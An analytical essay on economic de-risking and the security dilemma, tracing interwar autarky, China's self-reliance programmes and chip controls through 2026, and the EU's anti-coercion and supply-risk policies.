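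A small tariff still benefits the United States in the model, because the country buys enough to push down the price of its imports. The best policy raises trade costs by 13 per cent if the risk of war is ignored, and by 8 per cent if it is included. The case for cutting trade is stronger when relations are already dangerous, because a country that is likely to fight gains more from reducing its wartime losses. Decoupling begins to bring a geopolitical benefit when the initial chance of peace is 70 per cent or lower, though at 70 per cent the benefit disappears once trade costs rise by more than about 20 per cent. In all these scenarios, even the best tariff raises American consumers' expected welfare by no more than about 0.1 per cent of consumption.

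The 3-point figure depends heavily on the assumed value of η. Mayer and colleagues couldn't estimate η, so they chose the value at which the chance of peace in 2018 just reaches 100 per cent. Any fall in the cost of war then raises the risk of war. If η were 28 instead of 28.8 in the example above, the same fall in dependence would leave peace certain. The calculation shows how hedging could make war more likely, but not whether a government's relations with its rival are near the point where this starts to happen.

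The scenario is also a poor match for most de-risking, because it raises the cost of all Chinese goods. An American stockpile of rare earths, bought from China, would reduce American losses in a war while leaving Chinese exporters as dependent as before. In the model, the stockpile gives the United States more bargaining power for the same increase in risk. This result assumes that China's government doesn't see the stockpile as preparation for war.

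### Precautions that look like preparations for war

In military affairs, a security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe, so the second state arms too and neither ends up more secure. Christie and Wigell's *The Economic Security Dilemma* extends the idea to trade. An importer may build up exceptionally large stocks of a commodity to survive an embargo, or save foreign currency to survive financial sanctions. A state planning an attack would do the same, so other governments can take these precautions as a sign of hostile intent.

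The danger of the misunderstanding depends on what the rival fears losing. Christie and Wigell distinguish essential resources, such as food and energy, from advanced technology. A great power that expects others to cut off its food or fuel, and cannot find substitutes, may go to war to secure supplies. Losing access to advanced technology does not threaten a state's survival in the short or medium run, and they think it would be extraordinary for a state to go to war over it. Most states have lived with a technological disadvantage for long periods without becoming aggressive.

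Technology controls can still cause wider alarm, because the target may suspect that restrictions on food or fuel will follow. Christie and Wigell therefore see a purpose in the American government's assurances to China that it did not intend a broad campaign against Chinese economic development. De-risking can also reassure a rival if the government names a few sensitive goods and keeps trading in the rest, because the rival then has less reason to expect a blockade. But such reassurances lose their value if the list of sensitive goods keeps growing.

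Rivals are sometimes right to suspect that a state hedging against economic coercion is preparing to attack. Before 2022, Russia's government ran a tight budget and replaced some imports with domestic products, while it also rearmed and used force in Ukraine and Syria. Christie and Wigell argue that European governments should have taken this combination as a warning. Economic preparation alone would have been weak evidence of a coming attack, but the military build-up made it much stronger. Russia's preparations still had a large gap, because its central bank had reduced its reserves in the United States but not those in Europe or Japan, and Western governments froze them within days of the invasion.

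### Autarky between the wars

The best-known example of fear of blockade encouraging aggression comes from the years between the world wars. The Allied blockade of the First World War caused 300,000 to 400,000 civilian deaths in Germany and Austria-Hungary, according to a CIA review of *The Economic Weapon* (2022), by the historian Nicholas Mulder. After the war, the League of Nations adopted economic sanctions as its first line of defence against aggressors. Mulder argues that Germany, Italy and Japan took this threat very seriously. To escape it, they sought autarky, or national self-sufficiency, and tried to conquer the resources they lacked.

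The League's threats had worked on weaker countries, helping to restrain Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, as *Revisiting Interwar Global Economic Governance* recounts. Mulder told the Hoover Institution that as late as 1940, Britain and the United States kept Franco's Spain from joining the Axis by threatening to cut off its oil. Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism* notes that such threats failed to deter the major industrial powers. A likely reason for the difference is that Greece and Spain, which was exhausted by civil war, had no realistic way to seize substitute supplies, so giving in would hurt them less than resisting.

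The clearest evidence of the link is Germany's Four Year Plan of 1936, which Hermann Göring ran. In the ChinaTalk interview *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, Mulder says the plan aimed to make Germany independent in fuel within eighteen months and ready for an aggressive war within four years. He dates the announcement to the spring, when League sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia were still in force. The usual date is September, about two months after the League lifted the sanctions. German planners could have learned from Italy's experience on either date, but the September date makes it harder to present the plan as a response to ongoing sanctions.

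Reviewers differ on how much the threat of sanctions explains the aggression of Germany, Italy and Japan. The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* summarises Mulder as arguing that the threat "all but compelled" the three powers to turn to autarky and conquest. A Lawfare review of his book makes the weaker claim that the League's actual and possible successes "helped provoke" German and Japanese ambitions. The order of events favours the weaker claim. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, before the League had imposed sanctions on any great power. The League sanctioned Italy only after it attacked Ethiopia. Hitler had demanded land in eastern Europe in *Mein Kampf*, a decade before the Four Year Plan.

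Fears of exclusion that predate the League complicate this objection. Christie and Wigell cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who finds that Japanese leaders worried constantly about access to resources and markets from 1880 onwards. He also finds that German officials came to see war as necessary for growth after 1896, when other great powers moved towards economic containment. The League can't have caused these fears, but they support the more general idea that a rising power may become aggressive if it expects others to shut it out. In *Author's Response*, Mulder sees the same continuity in German plans for self-sufficiency. Both the First World War scheme for a Central European bloc and the Nazi scheme for all of Europe reflected the experience of economic war. Yet the Nazi empire was much larger than the earlier planners had intended, and fear of blockade alone doesn't explain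 the difference.

There are other explanations. Mulder told the Hoover Institution that the Great Depression gave the three powers their opening. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* suggests that sanctions contributed to escalation by offering steps between peace and full-scale war, which created uncertainty and encouraged tests of strength. If so, half-hearted threats were part of the problem, regardless of what the targets did to prepare.

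The threat of blockade probably sped up Germany's drive for autarky and strengthened the case for seizing resources, but it does not explain well why Germany first decided on conquest. A government that wanted only to survive a blockade would have needed synthetic fuel, but it would not have needed to set a deadline for an aggressive war.

The three countries also began from different trigger levels. Germany's autarky was a level 3 reaction to the wartime blockade it had suffered, and Italy's was a level 2 reaction to the sanctions of 1935. Japan, which had fought on the Allied side in the First World War, came closest to hedging in advance. Its leaders had seen what a blockade did to others and began preparing before the American embargoes.

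### When a hedge deters

The case for denial is that a state that can withstand coercion gives others less reason to attempt it. In the bank example, more use of the home system reduced what the dominant power could take from 40 to 20. Threats cost nothing in that model, so the dominant power would still demand the 20. Real threats do have costs, because exporters may lose sales and other customers may start to look for alternatives. If those costs came to 25, a threat would be worth making for 40 but not for 20, so the hedge would have prevented it.

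Oil stocks are a reasonable example of a hedge that is hard to mistake for aggression. After the 1973 oil shock, Western governments founded the International Energy Agency, whose members promised to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports and to respond together to severe disruptions. Christie and Wigell count five joint responses. The stocks are limited in size, the rule is public, and the oil is useful in any disruption, including a civil war in Libya. It is harder to establish whether the stocks have deterred an embargo, since a government that considers an embargo and decides against it has little reason to announce it.

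Failing to hedge can also be expensive. Western European governments made no serious preparations for losing Russian energy, and Germany chose to increase its dependence by supporting a second Nord Stream pipeline. Christie and Wigell call this economic appeasement. Between September 2021 and January 2023, European Union states allocated €540 billion to protect households and firms from the energy crisis, and Britain allocated €103 billion. The total was roughly double their annual defence budgets.

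The pipelines also illustrate how a hedge by an aggressor can make war easier. They let Russia send gas to Germany without crossing Ukraine, so Russia had less to lose by attacking Ukraine. A German minister said in 2022 that Germany had contributed to the outbreak of the war by pursuing Nord Stream 2 after Russia annexed Crimea. The evidence for this is limited, because Nord Stream 2 never entered commercial service and Russia was still sending gas through Ukraine when it invaded. But the mechanism is the one in Mayer and colleagues' model, with the important difference that the aggressor reduced its own dependence.

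Whether a hedge discourages coercion or provokes escalation should depend mainly on what it does to the rival. A second supplier or a moderate stockpile protects the buyer without taking anything essential from the seller, and it should usually discourage coercion when the seller wants only money or a change of policy. Escalation is a greater risk when the hedge also cuts off the rival's food or fuel, or closes a market that gave it a reason to keep the peace, and when the rival is strong enough to take what it needs by force. If war is already likely, a government may have to accept some of that risk, because hedging can then prevent larger losses.

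If a refinery takes five years to build, the supplier's threats still work during those five years, and the supplier may decide to act on them before the refinery opens. Starting during a crisis leaves the same gap, and the rival is then more likely to interpret any precaution as preparation for war. Slow projects are therefore safer to begin in a quiet period, even though voters and finance ministries are least likely to see the need then.

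## China's self-reliance policy and its results

China began one such slow project in February 2006, a fairly quiet period, when its State Council, or cabinet, published a fifteen-year plan, *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*. The plan aimed to reduce dependence on imported technology to 30 per cent or less by 2020, although Chinese firms could freely buy most civilian technology when it was published. China's industrial plans have made self-reliance a goal ever since. The record is long enough to compare each step with what foreign governments had already done to China.

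### What had happened before each step

The United States embargoed nearly all trade with China from 1950 to 1971, so by the strictest rule every step would be a level 3 reaction. The table counts only what happened after that embargo ended. It gives a second level for any kind of good that suppliers had treated more harshly than the rest.

| Chinese step | What foreign governments had done by then | Trigger level |
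|---|---|---|
| Science and technology plan, 2006 | Limits on arms and military technology for China since 1989; American sanctions on other states | 1 (2 for military technology) |
| Response to the Snowden disclosures, 2013–14 | American spying on China; sanctions that shut Iranian banks out of SWIFT | 1 |
| Made in China 2025, 2015 | Sanctions on Russia; American limits on chip sales to four Chinese supercomputing centres | 1 (2 for supercomputers) |
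| Dual circulation, 2020 | American bans on sales to the telecoms firms ZTE and Huawei | 2 |
| Third national chip fund, 2024 | American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China | 2 (3 for the most advanced) |
| Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | The same controls, with extensions | 2 (3 for the most advanced) |

The State Council's reasons for the 2006 plan were mostly about development. Chinese growth used too much energy, firms had little technology of their own, and importing equipment without learning to improve it would leave the country further behind. The plan's 68 priority topics included irrigation, dairy farming and flat-panel displays. Lv (2006), in a report for the State Council's research centre, also connected innovation with industrial structure and a new pattern of growth. But the State Council had foreign pressure in mind too. It wrote that in critical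 areas "core technologies cannot be purchased", and it expected pressure from technologically superior countries to last a long time. Two of the plan's sixteen largest projects concerned advanced chips, basic software and chipmaking, which later became China's most serious dependencies.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency collected data through American internet companies. Later documents showed that the agency had also broken into Huawei's servers. In Farrell and Newman's terms, this was the panopticon effect rather than the chokepoint effect, because the United States had read Chinese data but had not withheld anything. China's government responded in 2014 by keeping Windows 8 off new central-government computers. It also set up a national fund that year to invest in chipmakers, though partly for commercial reasons.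 Its banking regulator told banks to adopt "secure and controllable" technology, then suspended the rule in 2015 after foreign companies objected. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* says that in 2013 China began redesigning its economy around self-reliance and long-term confrontation.

Made in China 2025, which the government announced in May 2015, was much more specific. It covered ten sectors, from chips and aircraft to farm machinery, and an advisory body later added more than 250 targets, many of them for Chinese suppliers' market shares. A few months before the announcement, the United States had restricted sales of American chips to four Chinese supercomputing centres. This partial cut-off affected only a tiny part of what the programme covered.

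The first large shock came in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to ZTE for seven years, saying ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, so it stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and replace its leadership. In May 2019 the department restricted sales to Huawei, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

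In 2019 the head of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, told staff that they had spent years developing "spare tyre" chips in case Huawei lost its American suppliers. The work began before anyone had cut Huawei off, so it was a truly preemptive hedge, and a private firm paid for it. But HiSilicon only designed chips, and Huawei still depended on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make the most advanced ones. TSMC used American equipment, and the 2020 rule stopped it from making those chips for Huawei.

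On 7 October 2022 the United States expanded its export controls from single companies to the whole of China. It required licences to export the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips to China, and it restricted American citizens from helping Chinese factories make such chips. Japan and the Netherlands limited sales of some chipmaking equipment the following year. In 2024 China's government set up a third national chip fund, with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion.

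The National People's Congress adopted the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises "unconventional measures" for breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It also plans to develop high-performance AI chips, enlarge national oil reserves and strengthen its response to sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for foreign laws that apply to firms abroad. These targets resemble a list of chokepoints much more than the 68 topics of 2006 did. The plan also promises further opening to foreign trade, so the policy is still de-risking rather than general decoupling.

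### Four instruments

China's government has used investment funds to share the cost of new industries with state banks and private investors. Each fund pools their money with the government's and buys shares in chosen companies. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce, finds that state investment through such funds grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. Tax relief for innovation also grew by an average of 28.8 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022.

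Public procurement gives a new supplier its first customers. A state body can buy a machine somewhat worse than the imported one, and the maker can use the income and experience to improve it. The 2006 plan already called for favouring home-grown innovation in government purchases.

Local-content targets set the share of a market that domestic suppliers should have. The targets that followed Made in China 2025 were officially non-binding, but foreign firms noticed them. In interviews with Boullenois and colleagues, market participants identified 2015 as a turning point in many sectors, after which discrimination against foreign products increased. Foreign companies often had to move production to China to keep selling to customers with government links.

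Replacing foreign software in state bodies is China's most far-reaching self-reliance measure because it removes foreign products instead of supporting domestic ones. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that a confidential September 2022 order, known as Document 79, required state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027.

A ban on a foreign product is a clearer sign that a state fears coercion than a subsidy for a domestic one, as in Clayton and colleagues' finance model. The software order is therefore better evidence of hedging than the investment funds are. Even a ban isn't conclusive, since a government may also exclude foreign software to prevent spying or to please domestic producers.

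### Making other countries depend on China

Xi Jinping, China's leader, explained the other half of the strategy in an April 2020 speech, *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*. The speech set out dual circulation, a policy of relying mainly on domestic production and consumption, with foreign trade in support. Xi described the pandemic as a stress test. He said China had raised its output of face masks from 10 million to 500 million a day in under three months, but that the crisis had also exposed weak points in its supply chains.

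Xi concluded that China should fill its gaps by securing at least one alternative source for every important product and building a domestic system that could operate alone in extreme situations. He also concluded that it should extend its lead in industries where it was already strong, such as high-speed rail, power equipment, new energy and telecoms, to make other countries more dependent on Chinese supply. China would support this effort by stockpiling goods and keeping spare production capacity, even if most of these precautions proved unnecessary.

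China's apparent purpose in tightening other countries' dependence on it depends partly on the translation. One English version describes China building deterrence "based on artificially cutting off supply to foreigners", which sounds like a plan to cut off supply first. The Chinese phrase describes deterrence against foreigners who cut off supply to China. The official English edition of Xi's speech (2021) also gives it that meaning, but softens the rest. It omits a reference to "assassin's mace" technologies, meaning decisive hidden weapons, and describes other countries' dependence on China as China's "involvement" in global industrial chains.

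This policy deliberately builds counter-leverage. In the break-even formula, counter-leverage is meant to reduce the chance of a cut-off, whereas a second supplier reduces the damage from one. Counter-leverage did not prevent the American controls of October 2022, but in 2025 China's rare-earth restrictions helped to win a suspension of a new American rule. Tom's Hardware's *China seeks to enhance rare earth advantages* (2026) reports that the draft of the latest five-year plan again pairs a push for chip breakthroughs with one for greater rare-earth advantages.

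Xi also condemned the "weaponization" of supply chains in the same speech. A government can hold both positions if it intends only to retaliate, but other governments cannot verify that intention, and leverage built for deterrence can be used equally well for punishment. The Stimson Center's *Economic Coercion from the People's Republic of China* describes Chinese coercion as mostly reactive, but its triggers include political offences such as disputing China's territorial claims. Even countries that have never threatened China's supplies therefore have a reason to hedge against Chinese coercion.

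Xi presented dual circulation largely as a response to the pandemic, but early research for the five-year plan that adopted it began at the end of 2019, according to the China Leadership Monitor. By then the United States had already restricted both ZTE and Huawei.

### Where dependence fell

After ten years, China had broadly met its targets in about half of the ten sectors, according to *Made in China 2025* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The successes included electric vehicles, power equipment and ships. China fell furthest short in goods where a few foreign companies had long experience and controlled the specialised knowledge.

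| Product | Target for Chinese suppliers' share of the home market | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50% by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020; about 30% expected by the end of 2025 |
| Chipmaking equipment | 50% by 2020 | 16% in late 2024 |
| High-end machine tools | 80% by 2025 | About 33% |
| Robots | 70% by 2025 | 52% |

Some of the policy's targets were unrealistic, so missing them does not mean the policy failed. Chinese firms almost tripled their share of the domestic robot market between 2015 and 2024. They also held 33 per cent of world capacity for older types of logic chip in 2023, up from 19 per cent in 2015, and some analysts expect China to be self-sufficient in older chips by 2030. Cars, appliances and power grids mostly use such chips, so the growth in capacity greatly reduces China's exposure, though it does little for AI.

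Much of the fall in imports came from foreign companies that moved their production to China, which Boullenois and colleagues find in products including memory chips and some medical devices. A factory in China protects against a closed port, but not necessarily against a foreign government with power over the owner or its suppliers. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China that would not count as imports, but after October 2022 the companies needed American permission to keep supplying their Chinese factories with advanced equipment.

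This difference partly explains why evaluators disagree. The commission counts medicines and medical devices among the successes because China met most of its targets there. Boullenois and colleagues rate the same sector weak on both import dependence and dependence on foreign firms. They also find that industrial upgrading has sometimes increased China's demand for highly specialised imports, because more advanced factories need more advanced machines.

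### Lithography

Advanced lithography is the hardest test of the policy. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it export one to China. Chinese factories instead use older ASML machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. In 2023, the chipmaker SMIC used this method to make an advanced processor for a Huawei phone.

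Chinese toolmakers are behind even on less advanced equipment. The commission found that in 2023 they met only 9.6 per cent of domestic demand for the equipment used to make 14- to 20-nanometre chips, which leading manufacturers introduced about a decade ago. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced working chips. The government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

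China made chipmaking technology a national project in 2006, so on that timetable the lead time would be more than twenty years. By the shortage formula, the sixteen years China had before the controls of October 2022 were too few. Starting later would presumably have left China further behind, but lithography shows that starting early doesn't guarantee a substitute in time.

Chinese chipmakers therefore also stockpiled equipment, buying the foreign machines they could still get. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to about 36 per cent in 2024. Unlike a barrel of oil, a stockpiled machine can keep producing for many years, but it needs spare parts and maintenance, which foreign governments can restrict later.

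### What the policy cost

State-led investment in chips exceeded $150 billion by 2024, by the commission's count, roughly three times what the American CHIPS Act set aside for chip production. Over ten years, that averages about $15 billion a year, or around 0.1 per cent of China's output. Industrial policy as a whole costs far more. Estimates run from 1.7 to 5 per cent of GDP a year, according to *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. The International Monetary Fund working paper *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) puts the cost at about 4 per cent and estimates that the policy lowers the economy's productivity by about 1.2 per cent by drawing capital and labour into favoured sectors. Most industrial policy spending has little to do with foreign threats, so these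 totals greatly overstate the cost of hedging.

Chinese local governments copied one another's projects, and Boullenois and colleagues link this to excess capacity and stagnant productivity growth. The country's machine-tool makers cut prices to win customers, and their profits fell by 76.6 per cent in 2024.

*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) tested whether the policy improved the firms it supported. The government never published a list of those firms, so Branstetter and Li searched the annual reports of 3,486 listed companies and found 1,120 that mentioned the policy. Among manufacturers, they compared how firms changed after first mentioning it with how other firms changed over the same years. The supported firms received more innovation subsidies but showed little sign of higher productivity, more patents or better profits. The 2024 version, which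 the Stanford brief summarises, covers 1,657 manufacturers and finds an increase in research spending relative to sales, but still no clear gain in patents or productivity.

These results are good evidence that the programme did not quickly make firms more innovative, but weaker evidence about hedging. The main sample ends in 2018, at most four years after a firm's first mention, and leaves out unlisted companies such as Huawei. The study also does not measure dependence on foreign suppliers, so a Chinese firm that replaced a good foreign component with a mediocre domestic one would look like a failure even if it had become much harder to coerce.

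The programme also hurt China diplomatically. The Trump administration used it as part of its justification for the 2018 trade war, as Branstetter and Li recount. China's government then stopped promoting the programme. It stopped updating the official web page, and the industry ministry removed the name "Made in China 2025" from a funding notice while continuing the same funding. The American response had many causes, but publishing targets for replacing foreign suppliers gave those suppliers' governments a reason to act early.

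### Early hedge or ordinary development policy?

One explanation for this record is that China's leaders expected coercion and prepared for it well before 2018. The 2006 warning about core technologies, the 2014 chip fund and the early limits on foreign software in government all support this. Another is that the early plans were what any ambitious middle-income country might have written, and that firms changed suppliers only when American controls forced them to. The breadth of the plans supports this second explanation. A government worried mainly about a cut-off would have had little reason to include farm machinery along with chips, because no foreign supplier had comparable control over tractors.

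Chinese firms' purchases are more informative than official documents. In 2020, five years after the programme began and two years after the ZTE ban, China obtained more than four fifths of its chips from abroad. In 2022 American companies held over half of the Chinese chip market, by the commission's figures. Chinese firms kept buying after the controls of that October. Nvidia designed slightly weaker AI chips that met the new limits, and in August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth of its chips. Two months later the United States restricted the weaker chips too.

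The pattern continued in 2025. When the American government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of another weakened chip, the H20, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. This pressure suggests that the firms had not already decided to switch.

The firms' reluctance fits Kooi's model, since a company that buys a slower Chinese chip bears the whole cost itself. Subsidies to chipmakers reduce that cost only if the domestic chip becomes nearly as good or much cheaper. When American controls removed the better alternative, Chinese suppliers gained customers that years of subsidies had not won. But the controls also kept advanced equipment from those suppliers, and the commission thinks the controls probably delayed China's advanced chip industry further.

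Neither reading fits the whole period. The government's programmes began at level 1 with mixed motives, and concern about coercion became more prominent after 2013 and dominant after 2018. Most firms outside the state sector waited for level 2 or 3, with Huawei as a partial exception. These firms could switch so quickly only because earlier programmes, including some aimed simply at growth, had kept domestic chipmakers in business. Development policy can therefore provide some of the protection of a hedge even if nobody foresaw the threat, but it tends to spread money over many industries that no foreign government could have used against China.

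## The European Union's strategic autonomy and de-risking policy

China pursued self-reliance with broad plans and a great deal of public money. The European Union has drawn up more precise lists of what it needs to protect but has spent far less on protection. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements for 27 countries. The member governments, meeting in the Council, must approve most of the Commission's proposals, and they control national security and nearly all public spending.

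### From defence to trade

Strategic autonomy began as a military term. In 1998, three years after American air power helped end the war in Bosnia, the British and French governments declared that the Union needed a capacity for autonomous military action. European leaders applied the phrase to the defence industry in 2013, and it spread to the wider economy after the pandemic interrupted supplies of masks and medicines. In February 2021 the Commission made "open strategic autonomy" the aim of its trade policy, where "open" meant that the Union would keep trading.

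The table gives the trigger level of each economic step, treating coercion of one member state as coercion of the whole Union.

| European step | What foreign governments had done by then | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| Iran trade mechanism, January 2019 | American threats to punish European firms that traded with Iran | 2 |
| Investment screening law, March 2019 | Chinese pressure on Norway, South Korea and others | 1 |
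| Anti-coercion law, proposed December 2021 | American threats over Iran; Chinese blocks on Lithuanian goods | 2 |
| "De-risk" speech and Economic Security Strategy, 2023 | The Lithuanian case; Russian gas cuts | 2 |
| Economic security measures, December 2025 | Chinese limits on rare earths and on Nexperia's chips | 2 |
| New trade tool, planned for December 2026 | The same, and American threats over Greenland | 2 |

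Only investment screening might count as a hedge in advance, and its supporters mostly wanted to stop Chinese buyers from acquiring European technology. Even the screening law was a level 2 reaction if one counts China's 2010 rare-earth quotas, which affected European buyers among others.

### The attempt to keep trading with Iran

In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to punish foreign companies that kept trading there. The Union responded that August by extending its Blocking Statute, which forbids European firms to obey certain American sanctions. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to let firms trade with Iran without sending money between Europe and Iran. For example, an Italian firm buying pistachios from an Iranian farm could pay a German firm that had sold medicine of the same value to an Iranian hospital.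 The hospital would then pay the farm, and no international bank would have to handle a payment.

INSTEX completed a single transaction, a delivery of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. European trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

INSTEX replaced the payment channel, but companies were more afraid of losing the American market. If a firm earns €100 million a year in the United States and €5 million in Iran, a safe way to receive the €5 million doesn't protect the €100 million. The hedge against American network power also came too late. By the time European governments had built INSTEX, the firms that would have used it, including the French oil company Total and the carmaker Peugeot, had already left Iran.

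### From the "de-risk" speech to the measures of December 2025

In March 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that decoupling from China was neither viable nor in Europe's interest and that the Union should de-risk instead. By then, China had blocked Lithuanian goods in retaliation for a Taiwanese office in Vilnius and pressured companies that used Lithuanian parts. Wolf (2026) describes this case as a wake-up call in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*. Russia had also cut most of its gas deliveries to the Union.

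The Economic Security Strategy followed in June. Its three parts were promoting competitiveness, protecting against risks and working with partners. It also began risk assessments of supply chains, critical infrastructure, technology leaks and the use of economic dependence as a weapon.

The European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* (December 2025) promised a "paradigm shift" from reacting to threats to acting in advance. It set six priority areas, including supply chains, foreign investment and defence industries, and warned that governments and firms would have to accept some costs. Yet it appeared only weeks after China had stopped chip shipments by the Dutch company Nexperia. Many of its new measures are also promises to explore, assess or review. For example, the Commission would "explore" how to encourage firms in high-risk sectors to use at least two suppliers.

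### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, lets the Union retaliate against economic coercion. It is a tool of deterrence and does not itself reduce any dependence. The procedure has four stages:

1. The Commission examines a possible case, either on its own initiative or because a company has asked it to.
2. The Council decides by qualified majority whether a foreign government is coercing the Union or a member state. A qualified majority means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population.
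3. The Commission consults the foreign government and may try negotiation or international arbitration.
4. If the coercion continues, the Commission proposes countermeasures and the member governments vote again.

The countermeasures include tariffs, restrictions on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts and weaker protection of intellectual property. As Wolf points out, the Union can use the instrument against a threat that the other government has not yet carried out.

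The EU has never used its anti-coercion instrument. In January 2026 the European Parliament asked for it to be used when President Trump threatened to annex Greenland, a Danish territory, but the Commission preferred to negotiate, and Trump then softened his threats. *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, an article on the Macedonian news site Denar.mk, attributes this account to Politico.

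Trump may have taken the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument into account over Greenland, so the instrument has not necessarily failed just because the Union has not used it. But it did not stop China from restricting exports of rare earths and Nexperia's chips in 2025, and a government that has seen the Union decline to use it several times has less reason to fear it.

One obstacle to using the EU's anti-coercion instrument is the governments' first vote, on whether coercion is taking place. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 policy paper by Lukas Schaupp of the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), argues that political hesitation blocks the instrument at this stage, before governments discuss countermeasures. It proposes that the Commission make this decision while governments keep control of the response. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026)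 nevertheless concludes that the Union already has the tool it needs against coercion and mainly lacks the political will to use it.

France and Germany want a faster tool with the voting rule reversed. At present, at least four governments representing more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block the instrument. Germany, Italy, Greece and Hungary would together just meet this threshold. Under the Franco-German proposal, according to Denar.mk, the Commission could act unless a qualified majority voted against it, so the same four governments could keep countermeasures in place by preventing that majority.

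According to The Straits Times' *Why a 'killer switch' to tackle Europe's trade issues with China* (2026), France and Germany would use the proposed tool not only against countries that cut off critical supplies but also against those that ignore calls for fair trade. Europe's trade deficit with China is on course to exceed €360 billion in 2026. The deficit harms some European manufacturers, but it is a poor measure of exposure to coercion because many of the imports are goods that Europe could easily buy elsewhere or do without.

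### Choosing which imports to replace

The Commission's 2021 method for finding risky imports used three measures. It flagged a product if the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of its foreign suppliers was above 0.4, if more than half of the Union's imports came from outside the Union, and if those imports exceeded the Union's exports. The December 2025 document takes a broader approach. It lists five signs of a high-risk dependency:

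- One foreign country or its companies control at least 60 per cent of supply.
- Many sectors use the product.
- Defence or a critical technology needs it.
- The supplying country has already used dependencies as a weapon, or has threatened to.
- State-backed overcapacity exists or is growing.

The signs are "non-cumulative", so a product can attract attention without showing all of them.

Pisani-Ferry, Weder di Mauro and Zettelmeyer, in *How to de-risk*, a 2024 study for the think tank Bruegel and the economists' network CEPR, propose a stricter test. A product is a prime candidate for de-risking only if it meets all four of their criteria:

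1. Imports cover a large share of European consumption.
2. Few foreign countries supply it.
3. Buyers would struggle to find another supplier.
4. An interruption would be very costly, because users cannot easily do without the product or replace it with something else.

The number of risky products depends heavily on how officials apply such tests. The Union imports 5,381 kinds of product, according to figures from the economists Isabelle Mejean and Pierre Rousseaux that Pisani-Ferry and colleagues reproduce. The Commission's method flags 378 of them. Mejean and Rousseaux then compare imports with European consumption and remove products whose buyers often change suppliers. Their strictest cut-off leaves 49 products, which make up 0.5 per cent of imports by value. Twenty-one of these are inputs that many other industries use, and China is the main supplier of 12.

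A short list limits false positives, meaning harmless imports that officials mistake for dangerous ones. Suppose that 50 out of 5,000 products are dangerous. A test that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would produce a list of about 290 products, only 45 of them dangerous. Governments would spend most of their money on unnecessary hedges. A stricter test might find only 30 of the dangerous products but wrongly flag just 25 others. Governments would waste less money, but they would miss 20 dangerous products.

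Pisani-Ferry and colleagues accept that any list will miss some dangers. They therefore want the Union to combine de-risking with deterrence and a more flexible internal market, which would help firms find replacements after any kind of shock.

The strict statistical test missed at least one important danger, rare earths. Mejean and Rousseaux's concentration test did not flag them in trade data from 2015 to 2019, but China later showed how much harm it could do by delaying export licences. Mejean and Rousseaux had warned that old data might be misleading for green technologies because demand was growing so fast. Officials therefore need to add products they already know to be critical, which lets industries lobby for a place on the list.

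### Magnesium and solar panels

Magnesium, a light metal that manufacturers add to aluminium for car parts and drink cans, meets all four criteria. The Union makes no primary magnesium and covers only about 13 per cent of its needs through recycling, so it depends on imports. China provides 97 per cent of its supply, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Critical raw materials for the energy transition* (2026). That share alone gives a concentration index of 0.94.

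Other suppliers would be hard to find, because China also makes well over four fifths of the world's primary magnesium. An interruption would be costly too. When power shortages closed Chinese smelters in the autumn of 2021, European metal producers warned that their stocks would run out within weeks. Production recovered in time to prevent general shutdowns, but prices rose several-fold. Magnesium is therefore a strong candidate for a hedge, though the test does not show whether a stockpile, more recycling or a new smelter would be cheapest.

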